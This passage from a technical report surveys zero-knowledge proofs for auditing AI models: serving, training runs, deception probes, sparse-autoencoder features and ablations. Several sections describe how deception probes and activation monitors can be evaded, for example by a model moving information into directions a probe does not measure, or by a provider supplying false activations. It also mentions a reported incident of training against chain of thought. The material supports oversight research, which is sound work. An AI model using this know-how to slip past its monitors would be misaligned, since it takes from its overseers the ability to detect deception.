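A verified score is of little use to customers if the developer then serves them a different model. South and colleagues propose letting customers challenge any answer. The customer sends back the input *x* and the output *y*, and the developer must prove that *y* came from *x* using weights with the same hash as those evaluated. The developer makes a proof only when challenged, so it can answer customers at normal speed. Since it cannot predict which answers customers will challenge, it has a reason to use the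 evaluated model for all of them. Customers could pay for each proof and receive a reward if the developer fails to produce it.

Passing a challenge shows that the developer has weights that give this answer, but not that it used them when it answered the customer. If a developer secretly serves a cheaper model that gives the same answer as the evaluated one, it can run the evaluated model afterwards and pass the challenge. Only answers on which the two models differ can expose the substitution, so customers need to challenge a varied set of answers. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the benchmark, since a developer who tuned the model to the test questions would pass every check.

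### Proving the training run

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues go further back, to the training that produced the weights. Their system, ZkAudit, covers stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples and calculates how the model's error would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

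new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

If a weight is 0.300, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.295. ZkAudit proves a series of such steps.

1. The developer hashes every training example and publishes the hashes in sorted order.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which training visits the examples. Otherwise the developer could choose an order that plants hidden behavior in the model.
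3. For each batch, the developer proves that the new weights follow from the old weights and the batch.
4. The developer publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.

The series starts from random weights or from a public model, so the proofs account for every later change to the weights.

Training needs more precise numbers than running a finished model. If a program stores weights in hundredths, subtracting 0.001 from 0.30 gives 0.30 again, and the model never learns. More precise numbers need larger lookup tables, which make the proof slower. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier, proving one training step on one image takes 47.5 seconds when each unit is divided into 4,096 parts and 328 seconds when it is divided into 32,768. At the higher precision, classifiers of skin diseases, flowers and cars were at most 0.7 percentage points less accurate than with ordinary training.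 Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran the training in full and estimated the cost of the proofs from the proofs' running time. Proving that a classifier was fine-tuned to within one percentage point of ordinary accuracy would cost as little as $282.

Once the data and weights are fixed, anyone can propose an audit function *F*(data, weights), and the developer publishes the result with a proof. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues priced four example audits.

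- **Censorship.** A user suspects that a recommender system is suppressing an item. The audit compares the item's score with those of a random sample of other items. For a system trained on film ratings, 600 samples locate the item's rank to within 5 percentage points for $0.42, and 14,979 samples locate it to within 1 point for $10.59.
- **Changed inputs.** The developer trains the recommender twice, with different data or settings, and proves how far the recommendations differ. This costs $8,456, nearly all of it for the two training runs.
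- **Copyright.** The developer proves that no training image closely resembles a rights holder's image, by comparing features that a network extracts from each. For 1,020 pictures of flowers this costs $108.
- **Demographics.** The developer classifies every training image by demographic group and proves the totals, at the same cost as the copyright audit.

The copyright audit needs the training proof to show that an image was not used in training. Otherwise, a developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on another one. The training proof prevents this because any image outside the committed set would have changed the weights in a way that the proofs do not allow.

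ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture. It does not protect against poisoned data, which are examples that someone has manipulated to corrupt the model. It also does not show that the data are genuine. To audit a social network's recommender, for example, the developer would also have to prove that the inputs came from the network's real database.

### Proving the outcome of training

Language models are far too large for this approach at present. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, therefore leave the training run out. The name stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training" for large language models, but the system proves only what the finished model does on chosen text. The developer and an auditor proceed in this order:

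1. The auditor chooses a measure *L*, such as the model's error in predicting text, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test text *S*, too late for the developer to adjust the weights to it.
4. The developer runs the model on *S* and proves that *L* has the value *v*.

The usual measure is the loss that developers minimize in training, and a lower loss means better prediction. The loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in the text. If the model gave two successive tokens the probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08.

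The auditor can use the same calculation for other purposes. The difference in loss between texts about two groups of people is a measure of fairness. An unusually low loss on one passage suggests that the model memorized it in training. The loss on a set of refusals indicates how readily the model refuses harmful requests. The developer can also prove that the model does better on the auditor's text than an earlier committed version did.

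Liang and colleagues estimate proving times for 14 models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. For 512 tokens of test text, the times range from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip. The largest model has about 50,000 times as many parameters as the nanoGPT that South and colleagues tested. Committing to the weights takes longer, about half an hour for 13 billion parameters, but the developer does this only once. For the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the proofs are 17 to 20 megabytes, and checking one takes less than half a second.

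Liang and colleagues calculated these times by adding up separate times for all the operations in each model: the products with weight matrices, the products inside attention, softmax (which turns attention scores into proportions), normalization and the activation functions. They timed each kind of operation on artificial numbers, in arrays of the same size as the model's, and estimated part of the time for the non-linear operations from the measured trend. Softmax alone accounts for 56 to 64 percent of the proving time in the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of attention scores, so a long transcript would take much more time per token to prove than these short tests.

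The proof does not cover gradients or weight updates, so it takes the same amount of computation however long the training lasted. Kaizen, a 2024 system that does prove training, needs 882 seconds for each step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, according to Liang and colleagues. But a proof that leaves out the updates contains no information about the model's history. Two developers who reached the same weights through different training could publish the same proof. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against reading it as a guarantee of where a model came from.

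### The claim that a probe played no part in training

Some interpretability claims depend on that history. A developer can use a probe that detects deception as a training signal, for example by rewarding the model whenever the probe's score is low. The model may then become more honest, or it may keep the same information in a direction the probe does not measure. In the earlier example, *a* − *m* was (3, 4, 0), the probe *v* was (0, 1, 0) and the score was 0.8. Training might change *a* − *m* to (3, 0, 4), which would lower the score to 0, but a new probe in the direction (0, 0, 1) would give a score of 0.8.

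*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes unreliable once somebody optimizes for it. One remedy it tests is to hold some probes out of training and use only those for monitoring. A developer might then report a low deception score and claim that it never trained against the probe. The score means much less if that claim is false, and nobody can check the claim from the finished weights.

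A developer's claim about a model's training history can be false even when the developer believes it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a mistake involving chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic accidentally exposed that reasoning to the training signal in about 8 percent of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. This was at least the second such incident. An auditor who relied on the company's training plan would not have noticed the mistake.

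None of the systems above can prove that a language model never trained against a probe, but ZkAudit suggests what such a proof would have to contain:

- **The starting point.** The first weights were random, or they came from an earlier run with a proof of the same kind.
- **Every update.** Each set of weights follows from the one before by the committed training program. A single unrecorded update could have used the probe.
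- **The reward.** The program does not use the probe. It is not enough to search the program for the vector *v*, because a slightly different vector would have almost the same effect. A safer rule is that rewards may depend on the model's text but never on its activations.
- **The data and any reward models.** The developer did not use the probe to select training examples, or to label the data for another model that then gave the rewards.

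For a small image classifier that starts from random weights, ZkAudit's training proof already covers the first three. If the developer had added a probe's score to the training loss, the gradients would differ and the proofs would fail.

Even with a complete proof of one training run, a developer could still use the probe to choose which model to release. It could train ten models without the probe, measure them all with it and release the one with the lowest score. To rule this out, the developer would also have to account for the runs it discarded.

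### Proofs for the largest training runs

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to verify training runs as large as that of Llama 3.1, an open model with 405 billion parameters. They cite an earlier estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. They attribute this to the design of existing systems, which convert the entire computation to whole numbers and prove all of it. They propose proving random samples of the original floating-point computation instead.

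Before training, the developer commits to the training program, the dataset and the initial weights. At every step, it publishes hashes of six intermediate arrays from each layer. The auditor's devices hash the traffic between the machines, so the developer cannot invent records of a run that never happened. The auditor later picks steps at random, and the developer reruns them and proves that randomly chosen entries in the arrays are correct. If 4,605 entries are checked per array, the probability of missing an error that affects at least 1 percent of the entries is about 10⁻²⁰.

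The chips have to give exactly the same result when the developer repeats a step. Making them do so slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a total overhead of 2 to 10 percent for a $100 million run, including about $326,000 for the proofs. They expect a first working version of the design, which nobody has built yet, to take about three years.

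One part of the design is close to what a developer would need to prove the probe claim. The developer can commit in advance to a rule for the whole training run, such as a limit on total computation or a ban on reinforcement learning (training that uses rewards). Each later proof also shows that the run still obeys the rule. Another such rule could be that no reward depends on activations.

The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, where a developer would be most likely to use a probe as a reward. To extend it, the developer would have to commit to the random numbers used in sampling and prove that the recorded transcripts came from the model as it was at that stage of training. The developer would also have to commit to the reward and provide a separate training record for any model that helps calculate it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and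 programming tasks, where a fixed rule determines whether an answer is right.

They regard the gradient calculation as the riskiest part of the protocol. They say nobody has yet proved it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic for a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) with even a million parameters. If a fundamental obstacle prevents this, they would have to redesign the protocol.

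Random sampling is also better at catching widespread errors than rare ones. If a mistake affected 8 percent of all training steps, a sample of 100 steps would miss it only about once in 4,000 audits. But if a developer deliberately used a probe in 10 steps out of 100,000, a sample of 1,000 steps would include at least one of them only about a tenth of the time. Proving that the developer never used the probe therefore requires proving every step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of proving one full step at about $14,000, even with sampling inside the step. Proving 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training run.

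An option that needs less computation is to create the probe after the developer has committed to the weights, just as the auditor in zkLLMPoT chooses the test text after the commitment. The auditor would write a new pair of prompts, and the developer would prove which direction separates their activations and how a transcript scores along it. This requires only a few runs of the finished model, and training cannot have used a probe that did not yet exist. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* also trains new probes afterwards, though without proofs. However, the developer may have trained against an older probe for the same concept, and if the two probes point in nearly the same direction, the new one may be unreliable too.

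## Proving claims about features, probes and ablations

Probes and sparse autoencoders take their input from the middle of a network, but most of the proofs described so far end at its output. To prove a claim about a model's internals, the developer would end the proof at an earlier layer and add the measurement there. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a zero-knowledge proof that runs from a prompt through a committed language model to a probe's output, a sparse-autoencoder feature or the effect of an ablation. The four statements below are proposed constructions. Each combines steps that existing systems already prove, but nobody has tested the combination.

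### The measurement as an extra layer

Suppose a model has 64 layers, the activation at each token is a list of 5,120 numbers, and a feature reads the activations after layer 43. For a prompt of 200 tokens, these activations form a matrix *H* with 200 rows and 5,120 columns. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for the first half of a sparse autoencoder, the encoder: *z* = *f*(*Wₑh* + *bₑ*). Here *h* is the activation at one token, *z* lists the values of all the features, and *f* is a simple function such as ReLU. A single feature needs only one row *e* of the matrix *Wₑ* and one offset *b*:

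feature value = ReLU(*e* · *h* + *b*)

For example, if *e* is (2, −1, 0), *b* is −3 and *h* is (4, 1, 7), the value is 8 − 1 − 3 = 4. To prove all 200 values, the prover treats the feature as one more small layer on top of layer 43:

1. A lookup shows that each value is the ReLU of the sum inside the brackets.
2. A sumcheck reduces the claim about the sums to one value of *e*'s formula and one value of *H*'s formula.
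3. The prover opens the value for *e* against a commitment to the feature.
4. The proof of layer 43 reduces the claim about *H* to a claim about layer 42, and so on back to the prompt.

The proof omits layers 44 to 64 because they cannot affect *H*. If the developer also proves the model's answer to the prompt, the proof of layer 44 produces another claim about *H*, and the prover merges the two claims with random coefficients.

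Some existing designs could already support such a measurement. *NanoZK* (2026) uses a separate proof for each layer, with commitments to the hidden activations that enter and leave it. A proof about a feature could start from the commitment to layer 43's output without changing the layer proofs. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the developer also commits to every layer's activations, and a new audit measure changes only the last step.

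A proof about a prompt must cover the computation from the prompt onward. If it started from activations that the developer supplied, it would show only that some list of numbers gives the stated reading. South and colleagues proved only the computation in the second half of an image generator, starting from chosen points in its internal space, which was enough because their claim was about those points.

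### A feature that fires on 900 of 1,000 prompts

Suppose a developer reports that a "deception" feature fires on 900 of 1,000 prompts labeled deceptive. "Fires" means that the feature's highest value at any token of the prompt exceeds a threshold *θ*. The developer would have to prove:

"I know weights *W* and a feature (*e*, *b*) that match their commitments, and the feature's highest value after layer 43 exceeds *θ* on exactly *k* of the *n* prompts *x*₁, …, *xₙ*."

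In the example, *k* is 900 and *n* is 1,000. For each prompt, the prover commits to the highest value *M* and to a bit *f*, which is 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't. It proves that *M* is the highest value in the same way as for an attention row. The equation *f*² = *f* ensures that *f* is 0 or 1. A range lookup then shows that the following whole number is not negative:

(2*f* − 1)(*M* − *θ*) − *f*

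If *M* is 4 and *θ* is 3, the correct bit, 1, gives 1 − 1 = 0, which passes, while the wrong bit, 0, gives −1, which fails. Finally, the prover shows that the 1,000 bits add up to 900. The proof uses the same equations for every prompt, so it does not reveal which prompts made the feature fire.

| Item | What a reader of the claim holds |
|---|---|
| The prompts and their labels | The full text |
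| The layer, the threshold and the definition of "fires" | The full text |
| The count | The number 900 |
| The weights | A commitment |
| The feature's direction *e* and offset *b* | A commitment |
| The activations, the feature's values and the 900 prompts' identity | Nothing |

The developer must make both commitments before anyone chooses the prompts, as in Liang and colleagues' protocol. Otherwise it could invent a feature to suit the prompts. Given 900 prompts, it could pick one token in each and look for a direction *e* that gives a high value at all of those tokens. That means solving 900 equations with 5,120 unknowns, which is possible unless the 900 activations happen to be linearly dependent. The proof would pass even though nobody had found the "feature" by studying the model.

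A useful claim also includes a count for honest prompts in the same format, because a feature that fires on 880 of 1,000 honest prompts is responding mainly to the format. The proof does not establish whether "deceptive" is the right label for the prompts.

### The accuracy of a probe

A linear probe multiplies the activation by a direction *v*, adds an offset *c*, and calls the prompt deceptive if the result is positive. Its accuracy claim is:

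"I know weights *W* and a probe (*v*, *c*) that match their commitments, and the probe's verdict agrees with the label on *k* of the *n* prompts."

The proof is almost the same as for the feature. Each prompt again has a hidden bit *f*, which is 1 if the probe flags the prompt as deceptive and 0 otherwise. Because the labels are public, the score is *f* on a deceptive prompt and 1 − *f* on an honest one. If the probe flags 900 of 1,000 deceptive prompts and 50 of 1,000 honest ones, it is right on 900 + 950 = 1,850 of the 2,000, or 92.5 percent.

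Anthropic's grader probe used the cosine of an angle, which requires a division and a square root. The prover can avoid both by squaring. A cosine above 0.7 means that (*a* − *m*) · *v* is positive and that

100 · ((*a* − *m*) · *v*)² > 49 · ‖*a* − *m*‖² · ‖*v*‖²

With the earlier values of (3, 4, 0) for *a* − *m* and (0, 1, 0) for *v*, the inequality becomes 1,600 > 1,225, so the probe fires. With 5,120 8-bit numbers, each side can reach about 10¹⁸. Values that large would wrap around in Sable but fit below FlashProve's larger prime.

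### Reconstruction error and sparsity

The second half of a sparse autoencoder, the decoder, turns the feature values back into an approximate activation *ĥ*. Two numbers summarize its quality. One is the reconstruction error, which measures how far *ĥ* is from *h*, and the other is the average number of active features per token. A claim with invented limits could be:

"I know weights *W* and an autoencoder that match their commitments. Over all tokens of the prompts, the sum of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² is at most 10 percent of the sum of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖², and on average at most 60 features are active."

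Here *h̄* is the average activation. To avoid a division, the prover shows that ten times the first sum is no larger than the second. It must also prove that *h̄* is the average, because any other point would make the second sum larger and the error look smaller. For example, the squared distances of 4 and 6 from their average, 5, add up to 2, but their squared distances from 0 add up to 52.

The limits on reconstruction error and the number of active features have to hold in the same run, because an autoencoder can meet the first alone by copying its input through thousands of active features, or the second alone by switching off every feature and reconstructing nothing.

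The statement must also fix the rule that decides which features count as active. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) keeps the *k* largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero, and notes that not every published autoencoder uses this rule. The prover could prove this step by supplying a cut-off value and showing that exactly *k* values are at or above it, though ties need a further rule. Under this rule, even a claim about one feature requires computing every feature's value, because whether a feature stays active depends on the others. For 100,000 features, the encoder alone takes 512 million multiplications per token, about as many as the weight matrices in one layer of Qwen2.5-32B.

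A small reconstruction error can still matter if it lies in a direction that the later layers use. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* therefore also replaces *h* with *ĥ* in the network and examines the resulting predictions. A developer could prove the model's loss both with the original activations and with the reconstructed ones, which means running the later layers twice.

### An ablation as a second forward pass

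An ablation claim compares two forward passes, or runs of a prompt through the layers: an ordinary one and one without the feature. The decoder has a direction *d* for each feature, and a feature with value *z* contributes *zd* to the reconstruction. The developer can subtract that contribution from the activation:

*h*′ = *h* − *zd*

If the activation is (4, 1, 7), the feature's value is 4 and its direction *d* is (1, 0, 0.5), subtracting 4*d* gives (0, 1, 5). Everything else in the activation stays, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

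The behavior also needs an exact definition. Suppose each of the 1,000 prompts ends with a question that has one deceptive and one honest answer, each a single token. The model's choice is the token to which it gives the higher score. The claim, again with invented numbers, is:

"I know weights *W* and a feature (*e*, *b*, *d*) that match their commitments. The model chooses the deceptive answer on 820 of the 1,000 prompts, and on 310 of them when the feature's contribution after layer 43 is subtracted at every token."

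The developer would prove it as follows.

1. Prove layers 1 to 43 once, which gives *H*.
2. Prove the feature's values and the subtraction, which gives *H*′.
3. Prove layers 44 to 64 twice, once from *H* and once from *H*′, with the same committed weights.
4. Compare the two answer tokens' scores in each run, and count.

The two runs share their first 43 layers, so each prompt requires 85 layer proofs instead of 128. The runs share no layers if the intervention begins at the first layer, as it did when Anthropic steered its model at every layer. If the model writes free text, the two answers diverge as soon as one token differs, and the proof must also cover the program or model that grades them.

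"Removing" a feature can mean, for example, replacing its value with zero or with its average. The choice can change the result, so a claim must state which replacement it uses. If the average is 1, the activation in the example becomes (1, 1, 5.5) rather than (0, 1, 5). *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) sets the same requirement for circuits, the small sets of model components that researchers credit with a task. It examines, among other things, whether each connection in a circuit is necessary "under a specified ablation semantics", meaning an exact rule for what replaces the removed part. It checks this with a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, and does not use zero-knowledge proofs. The construction for feature claims also works for a circuit claim about stated prompts. The second run replaces everything outside the circuit, and the developer proves how often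 the two runs agree.

The fall from 820 to 310 might also have happened just because the subtraction damaged the model. To rule that out, the developer can run the model a third time, subtracting a random direction of the same length, and prove that run too. A public source of randomness should supply the direction after the commitments are made, because a developer who chose it could try many and keep the one that did the least damage.

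### What the statement discloses

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement, so how much outsiders learn depends on which statement is proved. The number of possible answers limits how much they can learn. For example, a count from 0 to 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 1,001 ≈ 9.97 bits of information. The table compares this with other things the developer might publish, assuming 8-bit numbers.

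| Published | Information, at most |
|---|---|
| Whether the count is at least 900 | 1 bit |
| The count | 10 bits |
| Which prompts made the feature fire | 1,000 bits |
| The feature's highest value on each prompt | 8,000 bits |
| The full activation at one token | 41,000 bits |
| A dictionary of 100,000 features (encoder and decoder) | 8.2 billion bits |

The weights of a model with 32 billion parameters occupy 256 billion bits at this precision. If the weights had no regularities to exploit, recovering them from counts alone would take at least 26 billion proofs. No developer will publish that many claims, so counts are safe in this respect. But unmasked proofs from Sable leak so much information beyond the statement being proved that about 19,000 are enough to recover the weights.

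Counts can still expose single readings if outsiders choose the questions. If the feature fires on 900 of 1,000 prompts, and on 899 when one prompt is removed, it fires on the removed prompt. An outsider who can also choose the threshold can find the exact value. For a whole-number value from 0 to 127, the outsider asks whether it exceeds 63, then 31 or 95, and so on, and has the value after seven answers. A developer who takes requests for proofs would therefore have to restrict small or overlapping sets of prompts and repeated questions with different thresholds.

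Publishing a dictionary reveals the network's exact width, whereas Song's design would reveal only an upper limit. It also reveals the directions that the developer found meaningful. An outsider without the weights cannot use the dictionary to compute activations, but if they are shown a token's feature values, they can run the decoder to approximate that token's activation.

Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, describes a protocol for catching providers who secretly serve a cheaper model. The provider commits to the 32 largest feature values at each token. The customer then asks to see some of them at random positions and compares them with 96 reference readings. In tests on open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, the protocol rejected all 17 substitutes. The provider's extra work was at most 2.1 percent when it handled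 32 requests together. However, Liu says the commitment does not prove that the features came from the customer's text. The evidence is statistical, and using the protocol on a closed model would require publishing the autoencoder and exact feature values.

Keeping the feature secret prevents readers from examining it. One compromise is to publish a few texts that activate the feature most strongly and prove that its activation on each exceeds a high threshold.

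### The closest existing systems

*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proves the calculation of a reward model's score. A reward model is a language model that scores answers, usually to help train another model. It computes the score by multiplying the activation at the last token by a fixed direction, which is mathematically the same as a probe's calculation. The proof covers all the layers and this final multiplication, for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, making a proof took 206 seconds. Checking a proof took 2 to 5 seconds across the three models.

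The proof does not fully support a probe claim, for two reasons. First, it starts from the activations that enter the first layer, so it does not show that they came from the stated text. For the 1,000 public prompts, the developer would also have to prove the step that turns tokens into activations. Second, the proof does not fully hide the weights, because an auditor who checks it sees some values computed from them, as does the reader of an unmasked Sable proof. Liao and colleagues say that hiding these values would need a different commitment or opening method.

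Their measurements also show that the integer model can change a reading. For the smallest model, the average difference between the original score and the proved one rose from 0.15 at 128 tokens to 0.91 at 1,024 tokens. The two versions agreed on which of two answers was better in 98 percent of comparisons at 128 tokens and 93.5 percent at 1,024. A feature's value would probably change too, and prompts close to the threshold could cross it. A developer who counts 900 prompts in the original model might be able to prove only 890, and would have to publish the lower number.

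Liao and colleagues also tested what happens when the proved statement leaves out part of a proof's context. They took an ordinary proof of inference for two small models and changed the details attached to it, including the request, the model commitment and the numerical settings. The proof still passed because it didn't cover any of these details. So the proved statement must include the threshold, a hash of the prompts and the commitment to the feature. Otherwise a developer could attach a valid proof about one feature to a claim about another.

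Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, have published a zero-knowledge proof for a monitor that reads a language model's activations. The monitor checks whether an answer follows from the documents that the model was given. It averages the activations at about eight important tokens of the answer and measures the distance *D* from this average *a* to a vector *u* that represents the documents:

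*D*² = (*a* − *u*)ᵀ *S* (*a* − *u*)

The matrix *S* gives more weight to directions in which activations rarely vary. If the distance *D* exceeds a threshold, the monitor flags the answer. On medical questions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probability that an unsupported answer had a larger distance than a supported one was 0.942.

The proof covers only the distance and the comparison with the threshold. Yu and colleagues left out the model's computation because proving it would have been too slow. The two equations they prove don't include the model's weights, so a dishonest provider could enter the document vector in place of the activation and prove a distance of zero. The proof is useful only if readers already trust the provider to supply the right activations, so it doesn't remove the need for trust that a closed model creates.

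The reported proving time of 11.9 milliseconds also looks too short. An activation in this model has 4,096 numbers, so *S* has almost 17 million entries. In South and colleagues' tests, the same toolkit, ezkl, took 0.3 seconds for a network with 3,600 parameters.

Yu and colleagues offer a useful way to handle rounding. With 16 binary digits after the point, their integer version keeps 99.8 percent of the monitor's accuracy, compared with 82.4 percent for 8 digits. Rounding changes the distance by at most about 0.04 in their tests, so they lower the threshold by that amount to avoid missing any risky answers. A developer could similarly count a prompt only if the feature exceeds the threshold by a margin. But the margin would have to cover the rounding error from all 43 layers, which could be much larger.

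### A proved explanation of a hidden model

A complete proof of an explanation exists for much smaller models. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that refuses a loan based on a secret model's output and must explain the decision. The bank has an incentive to give an explanation the customer cannot contest, and it could use one model for decisions and another for explanations.

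The explanation comes from LIME, a widely used black-box method. It creates random variations of the customer's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula that approximates the model's decisions. The largest coefficients give the explanation, for instance that income and existing debt mattered most. Unlike features and probes, LIME doesn't use activations, so the proof needs only the model's ordinary outputs.

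The bank first commits to the model's weights. For each customer, it then proves that it carried out four steps correctly:

- **Sampling.** The bank commits to one random number in advance and the customer supplies another. A hash function keyed with their sum generates the variations, so the bank cannot pick convenient ones.
- **Weighting.** Closer variations can count for more, according to an exponential function that the proof handles with a lookup table.
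- **Decisions.** The committed model gave the stated decision on every variation.
- **Fitting.** The linear formula is close to the best one.

Proving every step of the search for the best formula would take a lot of computation, but checking the result is much easier. For example, suppose the bank must choose *w* to minimize ½(*w* − 3)² + |*w*|. Its answer is *w* = 2.1, which gives 2.505. To show that no other *w* does much better, the bank supplies a second number *u* between −1 and 1. Since |*w*| is at least *uw*, the expression is at least 3*u* − ½*u*² for every *w*. For *u* = 1 this lower limit is 2.5, so the answer is within 0.005 of the best possible. The difference between the two values is called the duality gap, and the proof only has to show that it is small.

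Yadav and colleagues tested this on three standard income and credit datasets, with 14 to 23 facts about each person. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units and fewer than 1,000 weights, and the other models were forests of five or six decision trees. With 300 variations per explanation, the neural-network proofs took at most about 1.5 minutes to make and 0.12 seconds to check, and were no larger than 13 kilobytes. The researchers used a server with 64 processors but did not deliberately divide the work among them.

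The proof guarantees that the bank followed LIME, but LIME's formula may describe the model badly. If the customer is far from where the decision would change, all the variations may lead to the same refusal, and the coefficients mean nothing. Yadav and colleagues therefore built another version, BorderLIME, which first searches for a nearby point with the opposite decision and explains the model there. Its proofs took 4.85 minutes to make and 0.30 seconds to check, compared with 1.17 minutes and 0.11 seconds for the corresponding version of ordinary LIME.

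Faithfulness was measured separately, by generating 1,000 points near the customer and counting how often the linear formula and the model agreed. BorderLIME's explanations were at least as faithful as ordinary LIME's, and sometimes more so. The bank's proof does not cover this rate of agreement. It could, but the bank would have to prove another 1,000 decisions. The customer would then know how closely the formula matches the model nearby.

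Even a high share would not rule out deliberate deception. Yadav and colleagues point out that a bank can train its model to produce harmless-looking explanations while its decisions stay biased. The bank's proof would then be valid, because the committed model really does produce that explanation, and detecting the manipulation would require a proof of training.

The duality gap could also help prove negative claims about probes, though nobody seems to have tried it. Suppose a developer claims that no linear probe can find deception in layer 43. Proving that one probe fails is not enough, because the developer may have chosen a bad one. The standard way to train a linear probe, regularized logistic regression, also has a duality gap. The developer could use it to prove that no linear probe achieves a much lower training loss on the chosen prompts than the trained one, though a non-linear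 probe might still succeed.

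## Proving a property of the weights for every input

A proof that a feature fires on 900 of 1,000 prompts does not show what happens on any other prompt. A developer cannot prove by testing that something holds for every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 200 tokens. The developer needs a mathematical argument about the weights instead. If that argument can be reduced to a calculation with the weights, a zero-knowledge proof can show that the calculation was done correctly without revealing the weights.

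A short calculation can cover infinitely many cases, as the feature from the earlier example shows. Its direction *e* was (2, −1, 0), its offset was −3 and the activation *h* was (4, 1, 7), which gave a value of 4. Suppose the developer claims that the feature stays above 3 as long as no number in *h* changes by more than 0.3. The value can fall by at most 0.3 · (2 + 1 + 0) = 0.9, so it is at least 3.1 for every activation that meets this condition.

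The condition is the hard part to prove in a real model, because *h* is the output of dozens of layers and the developer would have to show which prompts keep it within that range.

### Compact proofs for a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues investigated whether understanding how a network works makes such arguments shorter. They trained 151 small transformers on Max-of-K, a task in which the network reads *K* whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Each network had one layer with one attention head (a unit that determines which tokens the network draws on), and its activations were lists of 32 numbers. With *K* = 4, the networks averaged 99.92 percent accuracy.

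Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem about a program, here called *bound*, that takes a network's weights and returns a number:

*bound*(*W*) ≤ accuracy of the network with weights *W*, for every *W*

The second part is a run of the program on one network's weights. If the program returns 0.95, the network is right on at least 95 percent of all possible sequences. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this run. They wrote 102 versions of the program.

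The longest version runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 17 million. This takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy.

To find shorter versions, the researchers first worked out what the networks do. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the network then copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. In (3, 9, 40, 12), almost all the attention goes to 40. The difficult sequences are those whose largest numbers are close together, such as 39 and 40.

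One shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For sequences that end in 12 and have 40 as their largest number, if the network outputs 40 when the remaining positions hold only 3s and 40s, and also when they hold only 9s and 40s, then it must output 40 when they hold a mixture of 3s and 9s. The program therefore needs to examine only sequences with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the least favorable order for each. This takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than running every sequence. The lower bound on accuracy averages 95.3 percent. The networks are usually right on the other 4.7 percent of sequences too, but that can't be proved with this method.

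Still shorter proofs examine parts of the network separately and use the worst value of each. Suppose the network's preference for the right answer is the sum of two parts, and both depend on the last number in the sequence. For one last number the parts are 6 and −4, and for another they are −3 and 5. The sum is 2 in both cases, so the network is right. A proof that adds the worst value of each part gets −3 − 4 = −7, which doesn't show that the network is right. The best of these proofs needs only about 2 million operations but guarantees just 70.2 percent accuracy on average. It moves the average of one part into the other before finding the worst cases. Without this step, the guarantee falls to 34.9 percent.

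The saving grows quickly with the length of the sequence. The table compares the three approaches.

| Numbers per sequence | Operations to run every sequence | Operations with at most three different numbers | Accuracy proved that way | Accuracy proved by the shorter proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
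| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

Running the model on every sequence of 20 numbers would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The second approach takes less than two minutes.

These guarantees are about an average, however, which is easy to estimate by sampling. If a public source of randomness picked 1,000 sequences after the developer had committed to the weights, and the network got all of them right, a reader could be 95 percent confident that it fails on less than 0.3 percent of sequences. That result is much stronger than 88.4 percent and takes far less effort. An argument about all inputs is worth the effort mainly when a single exception matters, because a random sample will almost certainly miss a failure that affects one input in a trillion.

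Unlike sampling, the proofs can also test an explanation. Some of the programs replace the head's attention scores with a simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, and then allow for the error. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention came closer to this pattern. An explanation that fits badly gives a weak guarantee but never a false one. Gross and colleagues suggest judging an explanation by how short and tight a proof it allows.

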